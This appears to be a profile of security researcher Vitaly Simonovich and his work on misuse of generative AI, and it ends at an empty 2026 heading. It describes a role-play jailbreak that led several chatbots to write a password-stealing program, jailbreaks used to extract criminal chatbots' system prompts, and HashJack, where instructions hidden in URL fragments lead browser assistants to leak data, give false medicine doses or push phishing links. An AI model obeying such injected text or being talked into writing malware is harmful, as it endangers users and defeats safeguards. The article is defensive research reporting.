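# Vitaly Simonovich: career and research on the misuse of generative AI

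## Who Vitaly Simonovich is and what he did before 2023

Vitaly Simonovich is a senior security researcher in Israel who studies how people misuse generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. He works at Cato Networks, a network-security company, as a member of its Cyber Threats Research Lab (Cato CTRL). He became known in March 2025 for getting mainstream chatbots to write password-stealing software, although he said he had never written malware. His later work includes HashJack, a way to hide instructions to AI browser assistants in a web address. He previously worked on the security of websites and the software and databases behind them.

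Cato has also given his job title as threat intelligence researcher. Threat intelligence is the study of who attacks computer systems, how, and with what tools, so that defenders can prepare. The tools he studies are now often large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer requests in words or code, such as the model behind ChatGPT. Developers give these models guardrails, which are training and filters meant to make them refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests to get around these guardrails. The 2025 chatbot experiment used a jailbreak to produce an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords and other data from a victim's computer. HashJack is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user.

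### From the Air Force to web security

Little about Simonovich's early life is public. VentureBeat, which interviewed him in 2025, reported that he was born in Ukraine and had lived in Israel for 34 years, so he must have arrived around 1991. It also reported that he went from electrical technician in the Israeli Air Force to security researcher "through self-education", but it didn't give dates for his service or describe what he studied or how. Neither VentureBeat nor Cato mentions a degree.

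His company biography, Cato Networks' *Vitaly Simonovich*, credits him with more than eight years in cybersecurity, mostly in application security (protecting programs that people reach over the web) and data security (protecting the databases where those programs keep their records). The biography is undated, so it doesn't establish when he started. It names his first security employers as Incapsula and Imperva, where he led teams of security analysts and researchers.

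Imperva sold protection for websites and databases. Its best-known kind of product is the web application firewall, which inspects each incoming request to a website and blocks the ones that look like attacks. Customers originally ran these firewalls in their own data centres. Incapsula offered the same sort of filtering as a cloud service, routing a customer's web traffic through its own network and sending on only what passed inspection. The service also absorbed distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic from many machines until it stops responding, and it sped up delivery by running data centres around the world.

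Imperva already owned most of Incapsula when it announced, in *Combination creates industry-leading cloud security and compliance offerings* (2014), an agreement in principle to buy the remaining shares. eWEEK's *Imperva consolidates security holdings with two acquisitions* put the existing stake at about 80 percent. Imperva had funded Incapsula about four years earlier, and Incapsula built its firewall on Imperva's technology. Simonovich's time at the two companies was therefore probably one continuous stretch in the same corporate family. Cato does not break down his years between them, and he may have stayed in the same job while his employer's name changed.

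Simonovich's present employer, Cato Networks, is connected to Imperva and Incapsula through its co-founders. Shlomo Kramer, who was Imperva's chief executive at the time of the Incapsula deal, co-founded Imperva and then, in 2015, Cato, according to the venture capital firm Greylock. Gur Shatz, his co-founder at Cato, had been a vice president at Imperva and then co-founder and chief executive of Incapsula, according to his Cato Networks biography, *Gur Shatz*. These connections make Cato an unsurprising next employer for someone with Simonovich's background, but they don't show how he got the job.

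A company like Imperva appeals to researchers because of its data. By 2014 it had more than 3,000 customers in over 75 countries, and a firm that filters traffic for that many organisations can watch a new attack spread across them. Imperva says its threat research team includes analysts, data scientists, reverse engineers (people who take software apart to learn how it works) and people who look for unknown flaws. The team's findings are used in Imperva's products and published on its blog.

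### What he published at Imperva

Simonovich's posts on Imperva's blog are the best public evidence of what he knew before he turned to AI. Security Boulevard, which carries posts from security companies' blogs, lists eight Imperva posts under his name. One is about criminals who took over hundreds of poorly secured servers to mine cryptocurrency. Two are about DDoS attacks, including one that peaked at 292,000 requests per second. Another analyzes a bot that buys limited-edition trainers before people can.

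#### Exposed cloud databases, October 2020

The first of them, *Never Leave Your Cloud Database Publicly Accessible*, is dated 14 October 2020, and Imperva credits it to Simonovich alone. It examines a common mistake, in which someone at a company makes a rented cloud database reachable from the whole internet with a few clicks. To find out what happens next, the researchers set up honeypots, decoy systems meant only to attract attackers. They created several databases on Amazon's cloud, filled them with personal and payment data as bait, and left them open.

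Over one month they recorded 23,000 attempts to connect. Most of the early activity was password guessing, sometimes from a single internet address and sometimes from as many as 115, with 170 different usernames tried. Some attackers who got in acted immediately. Others disconnected at once and kept the working password for later, and one came back after five days. Attackers checked whether the data was worth anything, created extra accounts so they could return, or changed the existing passwords and locked the owner out.

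Many attackers wanted a ransom. In the case Simonovich followed most closely, the attacker copied the data, deleted the database, and replaced it with one of the same name that held only a ransom note. The attacker then added an administrator account that would have kept working even if the owner had changed every password they knew about. When the researchers wrote from a fake email address to ask for proof that the data still existed, the attacker sent a screenshot of the copy.

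That copy came from an ordinary database backup program. Simonovich wanted to know if this was typical, so the team downloaded a couple of stolen databases from hacker forums and found signs of standard administration tools there too. He had expected sophisticated techniques but concluded that attackers often do without them. A couple of databases and a handful of decoys on one provider's cloud are too small a sample to show how common each kind of attack is. Even so, a program that administrators use every day will not set off an alarm just by being present.

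Based on what he had observed, he advised defenders to turn off public access, change default passwords, and enforce rules on password complexity, expiry and lockout. He then advised searching the database's logs for new accounts, unexpected password changes and runs of failed logins. He also recommended an Imperva product that could detect some of this activity.

#### The WebLogic flaw, November 2020

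The second post came less than three weeks later, on 2 November 2020, according to Vulners, an index of security publications. It covered a flaw in Oracle WebLogic Server, a platform on which companies run Java web applications. The flaw is listed as CVE-2020-14882 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. It allowed an attacker to take complete control of a vulnerable server over the network without logging in. Criminals already often attacked WebLogic servers to mine cryptocurrency or get further into a company's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Easily exploitable RCE in Oracle WebLogic Server under attack (CVE-2020-14882)*.

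Imperva's *Bug hunting for a quick buck using WebLogic vulnerability (CVE-2020–14882)* is mainly about how quickly people tried to exploit the flaw and who did so first. A video demonstrating the attack appeared on 28 October 2020, and the researchers found the first attempts in Imperva's traffic data from that same day. Many came from tools popular with bug hunters, who look for flaws in companies' systems and report them for a reward. Bug hunters keep databases of which companies run which software, so when a new WebLogic flaw appears, they can automatically test every WebLogic site on their list. One scanning tool was used against the flaw a day before its public library included a test for it, so somebody had written their own within hours.

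The evidence that these were bug hunters was the label that a program sends with each web request to identify itself. The sender can set that label to anything, and a criminal can download the same free tools. The post also records attempts to install backdoors and malware, which no honest bug hunter would do. The early traffic was therefore a mixture, and the labels give a reasonable idea of who sent it but are not reliable.

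This time the post gives defenders less direct advice. It has no patching instructions, and its main message to customers is that Imperva's firewall had blocked the attempts with its existing protections. The timing is more useful to everyone else, because a company that waits even a day to act after a public demonstration may already have been targeted.

#### Log4Shell, January 2022

The third post dealt with a much bigger event, the disclosure in December 2021 of a flaw called Log4Shell. The flaw was in Log4j, a free Java component that a huge number of applications use to log errors and other events. An attacker could send such an application specially written text and, when Log4j recorded it, gain the ability to run commands on the machine. Log4Shell received the maximum severity score of 10. Imperva dates the post to 6 January 2022 and credits it to Vitaly, Daniel and Nathan, giving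 only their first names. How they divided the work is unknown.

Imperva's *Log4Shell log4j Remote Code Execution* reports over 102 million exploitation attempts across thousands of sites since the disclosure on 9 December. Within the first ten days, the rate reached almost 1.3 million attempts an hour, and as many as 25,000 sites were attacked in a single hour. Financial services received the largest share, at 29.6 percent, and nearly half of all attempts went to sites in the United States. Imperva saw little deliberate targeting in this pattern, because most attackers were sending the same attack everywhere in the hope that it would work somewhere. The volume suggested that they had automated the work very quickly.

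The 102 million figure counts attempts that Imperva's firewall saw and blocked, so it doesn't measure how many systems attackers broke into elsewhere. Some of these requests only checked whether a site was vulnerable, which legitimate researchers were also doing. Others tried to steal cloud access keys, or to install cryptocurrency miners and software for launching DDoS attacks. A few tried to protect the site by using the flaw to switch off the vulnerable feature.

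The authors advised customers to upgrade Log4j to one of three versions, depending on which version of Java they ran (2.17.1 for Java 8 and later), and to keep watching for further patches, since researchers had found more flaws in the same component after the first. Imperva had added a dedicated firewall rule within hours of the public demonstration. The authors also suggested a second Imperva product, which runs inside the application, for attacks that get past the firewall.

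They predicted a "tidal wave of breaches" over the following year, with more ransomware and illicit cryptocurrency mining. A year after the disclosure, Imperva still counted an average of 500,000 attack requests a day against its customers, roughly a seventh of the daily average in the first four weeks, if the two counts measure the same thing. The company also cited a study in which 72 percent of organisations remained vulnerable as of October 2022, partly because newly added systems kept reintroducing the flaw. The authors were therefore right that the problem would last, but attack counts don't show whether the wave of breaches came.

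### Teaching and competitions

Simonovich also teaches cybersecurity at local colleges, which Cato Networks does not name, and gives webinars and conference talks. In his spare time he plays capture the flag, a contest in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems or solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Cato says this keeps his skills sharp, but lists no rankings or prizes.

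## The move to Cato Networks and the claim of no malware experience

Simonovich joined Cato Networks in 2023, according to the author biography under *Cato CTRL Issues New SASE Threat Report* (2024), a blog post he wrote with Etay Maor, then the company's chief security strategist. By May 2024, Cato Networks was calling him a threat intelligence researcher and inviting visitors to the RSA Conference, a large security trade show in San Francisco, to play capture the flag with him and a colleague.

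Cato sells networking and security as one cloud service, which the industry calls SASE (secure access service edge). Customers send traffic from their offices, remote staff and cloud systems through Cato's network, where Cato inspects it. Incapsula had done something similar for traffic arriving at websites. Cato also carries traffic between a company's own sites, so its researchers can see some of what an intruder does after getting in.

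Cato CTRL is the team that studies this data. Maor, a founding member, had joined Cato in 2021 and had earlier managed malware research at RSA Security's Cyber Threats Research Labs. Cato had long published on threats but wanted a wider scope, and in May 2024 it released the first report under the new team's name. According to Cato Networks' *Cyber Threat Research* (2024), the team analysed 1.26 trillion network flows (records of one machine communicating with another) from the first three months of that year. Log4j, the subject of Simonovich's January 2022 post at Imperva, still turned up in 30 percent of the outbound exploitation that the team observed.

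The team also read criminals' forums. Maor and Simonovich wrote that attackers were using LLMs to improve existing tools such as SQLMap, a free program for finding and exploiting database flaws, and that some were recruiting people to build a malicious version of ChatGPT. So Cato CTRL was following criminal use of LLMs ten months before the experiment that made Simonovich known. The SQLMap example was also close to his earlier database work.

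### From databases to language models

Cato Networks has published at least two versions of his biography, which reflect his change of field. The version that lists more than eight years of experience in security doesn't mention AI. The later one, under the post with Maor, lists more than nine years and describes him as a senior security researcher who works on LLM security, "with a particular emphasis on jailbreaks and prompt injections", and looks for vulnerabilities in a wide range of other technologies. It still includes application and data security, now as two of five specialisms.

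His talks also turned to AI security. Cato Networks' *The Next Era of IT Security is Happening Now* (2025) lists an April session by him and Maor called "AI Threat Landscape". In June he was due to speak on "The Dark Side of LLMs" at BSides TLV, a security research conference in Tel Aviv. Cato Networks' *Take AI Security to the Edge* (2026) lists him and Maor for the 2026 edition of the April event, in a session with two Microsoft speakers on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

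Simonovich probably started working with chatbots partly because his employer asked him to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers*, Cato CTRL asked him to attempt a jailbreak of his own for its first annual threat report. In his quoted remarks, he describes what he did with chatbots but not why he started.

### The Immersive World experiment

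When Cato Networks (2025) announced the BSides talk, it quoted Simonovich as saying that the team had tried common jailbreak techniques on popular LLMs "but initially failed". The team later succeeded by inventing a fictional society where writing malware is a legal and respected craft, and having each chatbot play a character in it. Cato named this technique Immersive World.

In TechNewsWorld's *AI Chatbots Can Be Easy Prey for 'Zero-Knowledge' Hackers*, Kurt Seifried of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance gave an example of how reframing a request can get past a refusal. Most models won't name the best rock for breaking a car windscreen, but they will probably tell somebody planning a gravel driveway which rocks to avoid. The two answers contain much the same facts. Seifried thought a model that refused the driveway question would be too cautious to be useful, so developers can't solve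 the problem by blocking the facts themselves.

The fictional framing worked on all four models Simonovich tried: GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Each wrote an infostealer for Google Chrome 133, then one version behind the newest, according to HotHardware's *Researcher Alarmingly Tricks DeepSeek And Other AIs Into Building Malware*. He worked in a controlled test environment and filled Chrome's password manager with fake logins for the programs to steal. Cato kept the full code private but published extracts from his prompts.

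VentureBeat later reported that the work took about six hours, including rounds of debugging in which ChatGPT corrected its own faulty code. That time covers the successful run with ChatGPT and apparently leaves out the earlier failed attempts. In Cato Networks' press release of 18 March 2025, *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor*, Simonovich spoke of creating an infostealer "with ease". That description is generous, since the work began with failure and needed a new jailbreak, though six hours is still very quick for a first piece of malware.

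Cato then contacted the companies involved. In March 2025 Infosecurity Magazine reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had acknowledged the findings without responding further, and that DeepSeek had not replied. It also reported that Google, the maker of Chrome, had declined an offer to review the code. SC Media's *Popular AI tools tricked to create malware for Chrome browser*, however, says Cato shared the code with Google. VentureBeat reported that by August Microsoft had added fixes to Copilot and credited Simonovich. OpenAI had not gone beyond its acknowledgement, and DeepSeek had still not replied.

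VentureBeat also reported that Google declined because similar samples already existed. The infostealer was therefore probably not new as malware, and for Cato the news was how it was made and who had made it.

The report's advice was for organisations that run LLMs themselves. According to TechNewsWorld, they should keep a set of test prompts with expected answers, try known jailbreaks against their own systems, and regularly have specialists attack those systems to find weaknesses. This is sensible for a company with a customer-service chatbot, but it doesn't protect the company from malware that a stranger has written with ChatGPT, which was the danger in the headline.

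### Did the barrier fall?

Simonovich was playing the part of what Cato calls a zero-knowledge threat actor, someone who can't write malware and has AI write it. The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. The team seems to have coined it together. "We dubbed them the Zero Knowledge Threat Actor," Maor said on a podcast, according to DomainTools' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2025).

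In the press release, Simonovich concluded that "the barrier to creating malware is now substantially lowered with GenAI tools". His employer, Cato Networks, made a stronger claim on the download page for its *2025 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2025): "With basic tools, anyone can launch an attack." The experiment is much more relevant to creating malware than to launching an attack. Cato also sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the stronger claim.

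#### Was he a novice?

Cato said only that Simonovich had no experience of coding malware. Some reporters went further. HotHardware wrote that he had "no prior coding experience", and SC Media UK's *Chrome Infostealers Developed by GenAI Platform* called him "a rookie researcher", which is wrong, since he had led teams of researchers at Imperva.

Simonovich's background must have helped. He would have known what an infostealer does and roughly what it should target. He could build a safe place to test one and tell whether it worked or only looked right. Devising a new jailbreak after the usual ones have failed also takes some skill. A novice with a ChatGPT account would start with much less knowledge and skill.

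Cato's best answer is that the models supplied the specialised knowledge. SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI* reports that nobody told the models how to extract or decrypt the passwords. This step is central to an infostealer, and a specialist in websites and databases could easily not know how to do it.

It is less clear how much else he contributed, because the accounts seem to conflict. Simonovich told TechNewsWorld that he never asked the model to change anything and that it "figured out everything by himself". But SecurityWeek quotes Cato's report: "We offered suggestions, feedback, and guidance", and the human's character in the story was a security researcher who gave technical guidance. Both accounts could be true if he only passed back error messages and encouragement and left the repairs to the model. Nobody outside Cato can check this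 without full transcripts.

Another reply is that once somebody finds a jailbreak, people with none of Simonovich's experience can copy it. This seems right to me, but copied jailbreaks stop working. Microsoft fixed Copilot, and Erich Kron of the training company KnowBe4 told TechNewsWorld that a request can become harder to get through once many people have tried it. Chris Gray of the security firm Deepwatch said that it is difficult to keep developing prompts that work. A beginner who relies on copied jailbreaks therefore needs someone more skilled to keep supplying them.

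#### What can one participant show?

One person's success, without a comparison, can show that something is possible. That is nearly enough to judge the guardrails, since they should refuse every request for an infostealer and a single technique got past all four models. No larger sample is needed to support Maor's complaint in the press release that the guardrails should have blocked the jailbreak but didn't.

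The claim that the barrier was lowered needs a comparison group. Testing it means finding out how Simonovich would have done in the same six hours with a search engine and published code, and how many people without his background would have succeeded with a chatbot. A researcher could take a group of beginners, give a random half of them an AI model and the other half only ordinary internet access, and count the working programs. Cato's annual report drew on 1.46 trillion network flows from more than 3,000 customers, but those flows only record traffic on customers' networks in 2024, so they can't be used to answer either question.

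Figures on jailbreaks in general don't fill the gap. Marcelo Barros of Hacker Rangers, which makes security training games, told TechNewsWorld that 20 percent of jailbreak attempts succeed and that attackers need 42 seconds on average. Six hours is much longer, but producing a working program is a far bigger job than getting one forbidden answer out of a model, and it is the job that matters for the barrier.

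It was reasonable for Cato to publish a warning before anyone had the statistics, because a controlled trial takes a long time and AI models change quickly. But the evidence supports only the warning that a person like Simonovich can now do this, and the word "substantially" is a guess about everyone else.

#### From a test machine to a real victim

Simonovich's programs read fake passwords on a machine he controlled. A criminal would also have to get such a program onto a stranger's computer, keep security software from stopping it, send the passwords out, and use or sell them without getting caught. The published accounts of the experiment don't describe testing any of these steps.

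Maor and his colleague Tal Darsan have argued that AI helps with some of them as well. On the DomainTools podcast, they said that attackers can use AI to make programs that disable security software and to evade AI-based detection systems. They may well be right, but Simonovich tested a different claim, and the statement that "anyone can launch an attack" depends on theirs.

### What criminals have done with AI

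Other researchers had seen something like the zero-knowledge threat actor before Cato named it. Around the start of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, Check Point Research looked at underground hacking forums and concluded that many of the criminals using OpenAI's technology had no development skills at all. It called the tools it found "pretty basic". In one thread, dated 29 December 2022, the poster described experiments in using ChatGPT to recreate known kinds of malware. Check Point listed the case under infostealers.

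A later case more closely resembles what Simonovich did. OpenAI described a Russian-speaking offender who used ChatGPT to write parts of a program for stealing credentials from browsers, along with code for disguising software and for sending stolen data out. The offender asked for pieces that were not malicious in themselves and then probably assembled them elsewhere. Some of the requests were simple, but many required deep knowledge of Windows, and a beginner would not know which pieces to ask for. The offender used AI as an assistant, and the case is evidence against the idea that expertise no longer matters.

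Arkanix is an infostealer that its developer promoted in late 2025. ThaiCERT's *Arkanix Stealer Malware Found Leveraging LLMs to Develop Code and Upgrade Features* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Kaspersky, which found signs that the developer had used LLMs and so cut the time and cost of the work considerably. Cheaper development lowers one barrier to making malware, but it doesn't show that the developer was a novice. The developer offered Arkanix as a service in two tiers, with a control panel and a Discord server for users, and closed both two months after launch.

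A customer of a service like that needs neither programming skill nor a jailbreak. I think this comparison damages Cato's broader claim the most, because a criminal who can't code could already pay somebody who can, rather than spend six hours with a chatbot or a year learning to program.

The security firm Mandiant based its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025. The AI-related threats listed in its foreword are highly personalised messages for deceiving people, malware that queries an LLM while it runs, and attempts to copy companies' AI models. The list does not include beginners using AI to write malware. This is only weak evidence that beginners aren't doing so, because investigators may be able to tell little from a finished program about how much its author knew, and a beginner who gives up leaves nothing to investigate.

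Simonovich tested four models whose developers have since released newer ones, and Microsoft had changed Copilot by August 2025, so his result is a poor guide to whether the same story would work on a current chatbot. In early 2025 he also had to take faulty code through repeated rounds of debugging. Current AI coding agents can do much of that on their own, so someone who gets past a current model's guardrails would probably need less programming knowledge than he did.

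## Research on criminal chatbots, AI-driven malware and AI browsers

Since the infostealer experiment, Simonovich has studied two ways of using AI against people. Attackers can use it as a tool, for example to write malware or phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. They can also turn a victim's own AI assistant against the victim. *Highlights from the 2026 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (Maor, Cherny and Simonovich, 2026) covers both and describes AI as a new "attack surface", meaning another place where an attacker can get in. Companies have more control over attacks through AI assistants, because they can decide which assistants their staff use and what those assistants can access.

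### WormGPT as a brand

The original WormGPT was a chatbot for criminals. Its creator announced it on the underground site Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it that June. Simonovich (2025) writes in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* that it ran on GPT-J, a free model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation about €5,000. On 8 August 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs publicly identified the person behind it. WormGPT shut down the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity.

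Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product shut down. In October 2024 a user of BreachForums, another criminal forum, advertised a new WormGPT, and in February 2025 a user with a different alias advertised another. Customers reached both through the messaging app Telegram, where the October seller's channel had about 7,500 members. Simonovich got access to both chatbots and had each write a phishing email and a script to collect login details from a Windows 11 computer.

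Simonovich then wanted to know whether the sellers had trained their own models. Resellers of an existing model usually steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. He used jailbreaks to make the criminals' chatbots print their system prompts.

The February chatbot's answers named Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A few days later Simonovich extracted its system prompt. When he extracted the prompt again a few days after that, it had changed, and the seller had added instructions not to reveal it. He concluded that the seller was sending customers' requests to Grok through xAI's programming interface, with a jailbreak attached. The October chatbot's system prompt included an instruction not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model", a model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave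 technical details of its structure that matched Mixtral. Simonovich had "high confidence" that it was based on Mixtral. He also thought the seller had probably trained the model further on criminal material, but he gave no direct evidence.

A model's description of itself is weak evidence, because models can repeat what they learned about other models in training. The structural details could have come from training data, since Mistral had published them. The system prompt is better evidence, because a seller has little reason to mention Mixtral in instructions to a different model. xAI could have checked its own records for the Grok seller, but neither xAI nor Mistral answered CyberScoop's request for comment for *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*.

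Simonovich calls WormGPT a "brand name" for uncensored chatbots, which sellers promise will answer any request. The three products he describes share a name and a purpose but run on unrelated models, so closing one does little to the others. How easily anyone can close one depends on the underlying model. xAI can cut off a customer who uses Grok through its servers, but Mistral can't take back a model it has let people download.

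### Nytheon and Xanthorox

Six days before the WormGPT study, *Uncovering Nytheon AI* (Simonovich, 2025) described a platform that offered several uncensored models for text, translation, images, reasoning and programming. SC Media reported that all of them came from legitimate open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 or Google's Gemma 3. Somebody had already altered the version of Llama for uncensored fiction and roleplay, so Nytheon's operators hadn't needed to remove its guardrails themselves. Simonovich told VentureBeat in August 2025 that he had talked the operators into giving him a trial. "They didn't care about OpSec," he said, meaning operational security, or precautions against exposure.

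In the same interview he demonstrated Xanthorox, a ChatGPT-like service that cost $250 a month. When he asked for instructions for a nuclear weapon, Xanthorox searched the web and returned detailed guidance. The response shows a lack of guardrails, but VentureBeat didn't report that anyone had checked whether the guidance was correct.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, were less impressed with Xanthorox. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, they found that it wrote clear, effective malicious code in both of the programming tests they describe. But its internet access option only produced an error message, and it had no information on fairly recent software flaws, so it would have been little use for researching a target. It also answered in the character of a flirtatious woman, which they found annoying.

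The lack of internet access contradicts what Simonovich showed VentureBeat. The service may have changed between the two tests, which would also explain why Trend Micro gives the price as $300 a month.

Xanthorox's developer advertised it as running custom-built models on private servers. Sancho and colleagues doubted this because the system prompt contained a jailbreak, which someone who had built an uncensored model wouldn't need. Xanthorox's answers also repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro as the underlying model. Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models against its rules. Simonovich had identified the WormGPT models in much the same way, from their answers and system prompts, so Google's confirmation makes his conclusions more believable.

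Dependence on Google may also explain why Xanthorox was limited. A seller who lets customers browse criminal sites through a large company's service risks losing the account. The Trend Micro researchers argued that sellers took that risk because models they could run on their own machines weren't as good. The researchers recommended watching such services without fearing them.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller called "Trim". In March 2026, Trim explained on a criminal forum how to make Anthropic's Claude Opus model write malware. By June he was marketing an AI platform for penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses), so his customers no longer had to find a working jailbreak themselves.

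### Malware that queries a model

LAMEHUG is malware that queries a language model while it runs, unlike Simonovich's infostealer, which a chatbot wrote but which didn't need the chatbot to run. Ukraine's national computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) reported LAMEHUG on 17 July 2025 and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. Simonovich (2025) published his own account, *Analyzing LAMEHUG*, six days later.

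The attackers sent Ukrainian officials emails that appeared to come from a ministry. A victim who opened the attachment saw a document about cybersecurity while LAMEHUG ran in the background. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a site where people share and run models. It then ran the commands the model returned to inspect the computer and gather documents. According to VentureBeat, LAMEHUG used about 270 stolen access tokens, or digital keys, to connect to Hugging Face. Another version displayed AI-generated pictures of naked women to hold the victim's attention while it copied files.

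Ordinary malware contains its commands, so security software can look for them. LAMEHUG requested new commands from an outside AI service each time, so their wording could vary. But it depended on that service, which could cancel the stolen tokens. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes it as the first known malware to build AI directly into an attack in this way.

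Simonovich, who comes from Ukraine, had a personal connection to the case. "Russia used Ukraine as their testing battlefield for cyber weapons," he told VentureBeat. LAMEHUG was a simple program sent to real officials, so it could plausibly have been a test, but an attacker who only wanted the officials' documents might have done the same thing. VentureBeat was wrong to treat it as proof that his chatbot experiment had become "an operational reality", because the experiment was about people who can't write malware and APT28 is an experienced group.

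Candid Wüest of the security company xorlab discussed LAMEHUG at BSides Las Vegas, a hacker conference, in August 2025. "It's very basic, but it works," he said, according to SC Media's *The AI apocalypse isn’t quite here — yet*. Wüest had made a similar program, an otherwise ordinary infostealer that had a model write new code for it. He tried five models and got working malware about 80 percent of the time. Each copy looked different, which defeats software that searches for known code, but security software that monitors behaviour would still catch it because every copy did the same things on the computer.

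Wüest also said that AI needed "a lot of hand-holding" to write malware and that the person guiding it had to know something about the subject. This is much less true now that coding agents have improved. His argument about behaviour is still more convincing, because an infostealer has to open the saved passwords and send them somewhere, however well a model writes the code. But a more capable model might find less conspicuous ways to do this, and monitoring protects only the computers that have it.

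CyberScoop reported that, around the time of the WormGPT study, US intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google saw AI giving state-linked hackers some gains in scale and efficiency but did not think it had yet transformed their work. That judgement dates from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Stolen chatbot accounts

Criminals can also use mainstream chatbots through other people's accounts. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* reported in August 2026 that hackers were increasingly buying and reselling stolen logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of the logins come from infostealers, the kind of program Simonovich had chatbots write. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said the practice went back to late 2022, so it predates the original WormGPT.

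The owner of a stolen account pays for whatever the thief does with it. In one campaign, CrowdStrike saw a criminal group send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through a company's AI account. A thief's use can also pass for an employee's normal activity, because companies expect AI agents to work at odd hours. A stolen ChatGPT account gives the buyer a strong model, but it still has ChatGPT's guardrails, so the buyer needs a jailbreak for anything the model should refuse.

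CrowdStrike also reported an 89 percent rise in attacks involving AI. That figure covers attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, so it doesn't measure the trade in accounts.

### HashJack

With HashJack, Simonovich turned his research to the assistants that ordinary people use. Hurley writes in *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL* that Simonovich had already tricked models with long stories and decided to try a long web address.

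In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025) showed that an attacker can put instructions for an AI browser's built-in assistant in a link to a genuine site. The instructions go in the fragment, the text after a # at the end of a web address. Browsers use fragments for tasks such as jumping to a heading and don't send them to the website. But some AI browsers pass the whole address to the assistant as context about what the user is viewing. When the victim follows the link, sees the real page and asks the assistant a question, the assistant receives the attacker's text along with the question and may act on it.

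The attacker doesn't have to break into the website. The fragment never reaches the server, so the site's owner finds nothing in the logs, and tools that inspect network traffic, including Cato's own, miss it. Simonovich says Cato's tools can block some of the consequences, such as a visit to a phishing site.

He tested five products. HashJack worked on Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Claude for Chrome has no direct access to the fragment, he explained in Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*. On the three affected products he tried to cause six kinds of harm:

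- adding a false support number or chat link to an answer on a bank's website
- sending the user's account and contact details to the attacker
- presenting invented financial news
- persuading the user to install malware or weaken a device's security
- giving a false dose for a medicine
- offering a link to a fake login page

Only Comet sent data to the attacker, because it could open web addresses in the background without the user's help. The other five attacks worked at least partly on all three products. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches, so some attacks were less direct there. All five depended on the user believing the assistant and doing what it suggested.

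Simonovich called HashJack "a major shift in the AI threat landscape", but he told Help Net Security that widespread exploitation was unlikely because the victim has to follow a link and then use the assistant. His evidence fits the milder assessment better, since he used demonstration websites and did not report any attack on real users. In his original report, he also called HashJack the first known indirect prompt injection that can use any legitimate website. The 2026 highlights shorten this to "the first known indirect prompt injection technique", which is wrong because researchers were already describing such attacks in 2023.

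#### How the companies responded

Simonovich reported the problem to Perplexity on 30 July 2025. He couldn't reach the company, so he went through Bugcrowd, a firm that handles vulnerability reports for other companies. Bugcrowd closed the case on 19 August because it saw no security impact, then reopened it after he sent more examples. On 10 October Perplexity admitted that it had mishandled the report and rated the problem critical. Its final fix came on 18 November.

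Microsoft responded more quickly. It acknowledged his report on 20 August, the day he sent it, confirmed the problem on 12 September and reported a fix on 27 October. It said it had also dealt with similar variants.

Google received a report through Chrome's vulnerability programme on 23 August, and an engineer reproduced the behaviour within two days, but Google decided it wasn't a vulnerability. At Google's direction, Simonovich filed a second report with another team on 1 October, and that team closed it two days later as intended behaviour. According to Simonovich, Google does not treat control over a model's output as a security flaw, even when the output contains harmful instructions. It regards the effect as social engineering, or tricking a person rather than breaking into a system. Google accepted only one minor bug, that some links in Gemini's answers didn't go through its search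 page.

Google has a point, since Gemini sent no data to the attacker in these tests and the user still had to act on bad advice. But people usually protect themselves from phishing by checking that they are on the right website, and that check doesn't reveal a HashJack attack because the website is the right one. The false advice also comes from the browser's own assistant. Copilot didn't send data by itself either, and Microsoft still fixed the problem.

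The fixes are in Comet 142.0.7444.60 and Edge 142.0.3595.94, both from 2025, so up-to-date copies of these browsers should have them. Google's case was still unresolved when Simonovich published on 25 November 2025. Google did not answer Hurley's request for comment and doesn't appear to have announced a fix since. It is unclear whether the attack still works on Gemini, because Google could have changed how Gemini handles web addresses without announcing it.

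Removing fragments from what an assistant reads blocks only one route of attack. The security company Trail of Bits tested several AI browsers that can act for the user and found numerous exploitable flaws. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes some of the attacks to the assistants' inability to tell trusted instructions from text that an attacker controls. Simonovich's team had found a similar weakness outside browsers, where instructions in a customer's support ticket could make an AI system leak a company's internal data. Maor and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat everything an assistant reads as untrusted, give it access only to what it needs, and require a person's approval for risky actions. The last two measures limit the damage if an injection succeeds.

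### Work in 2026

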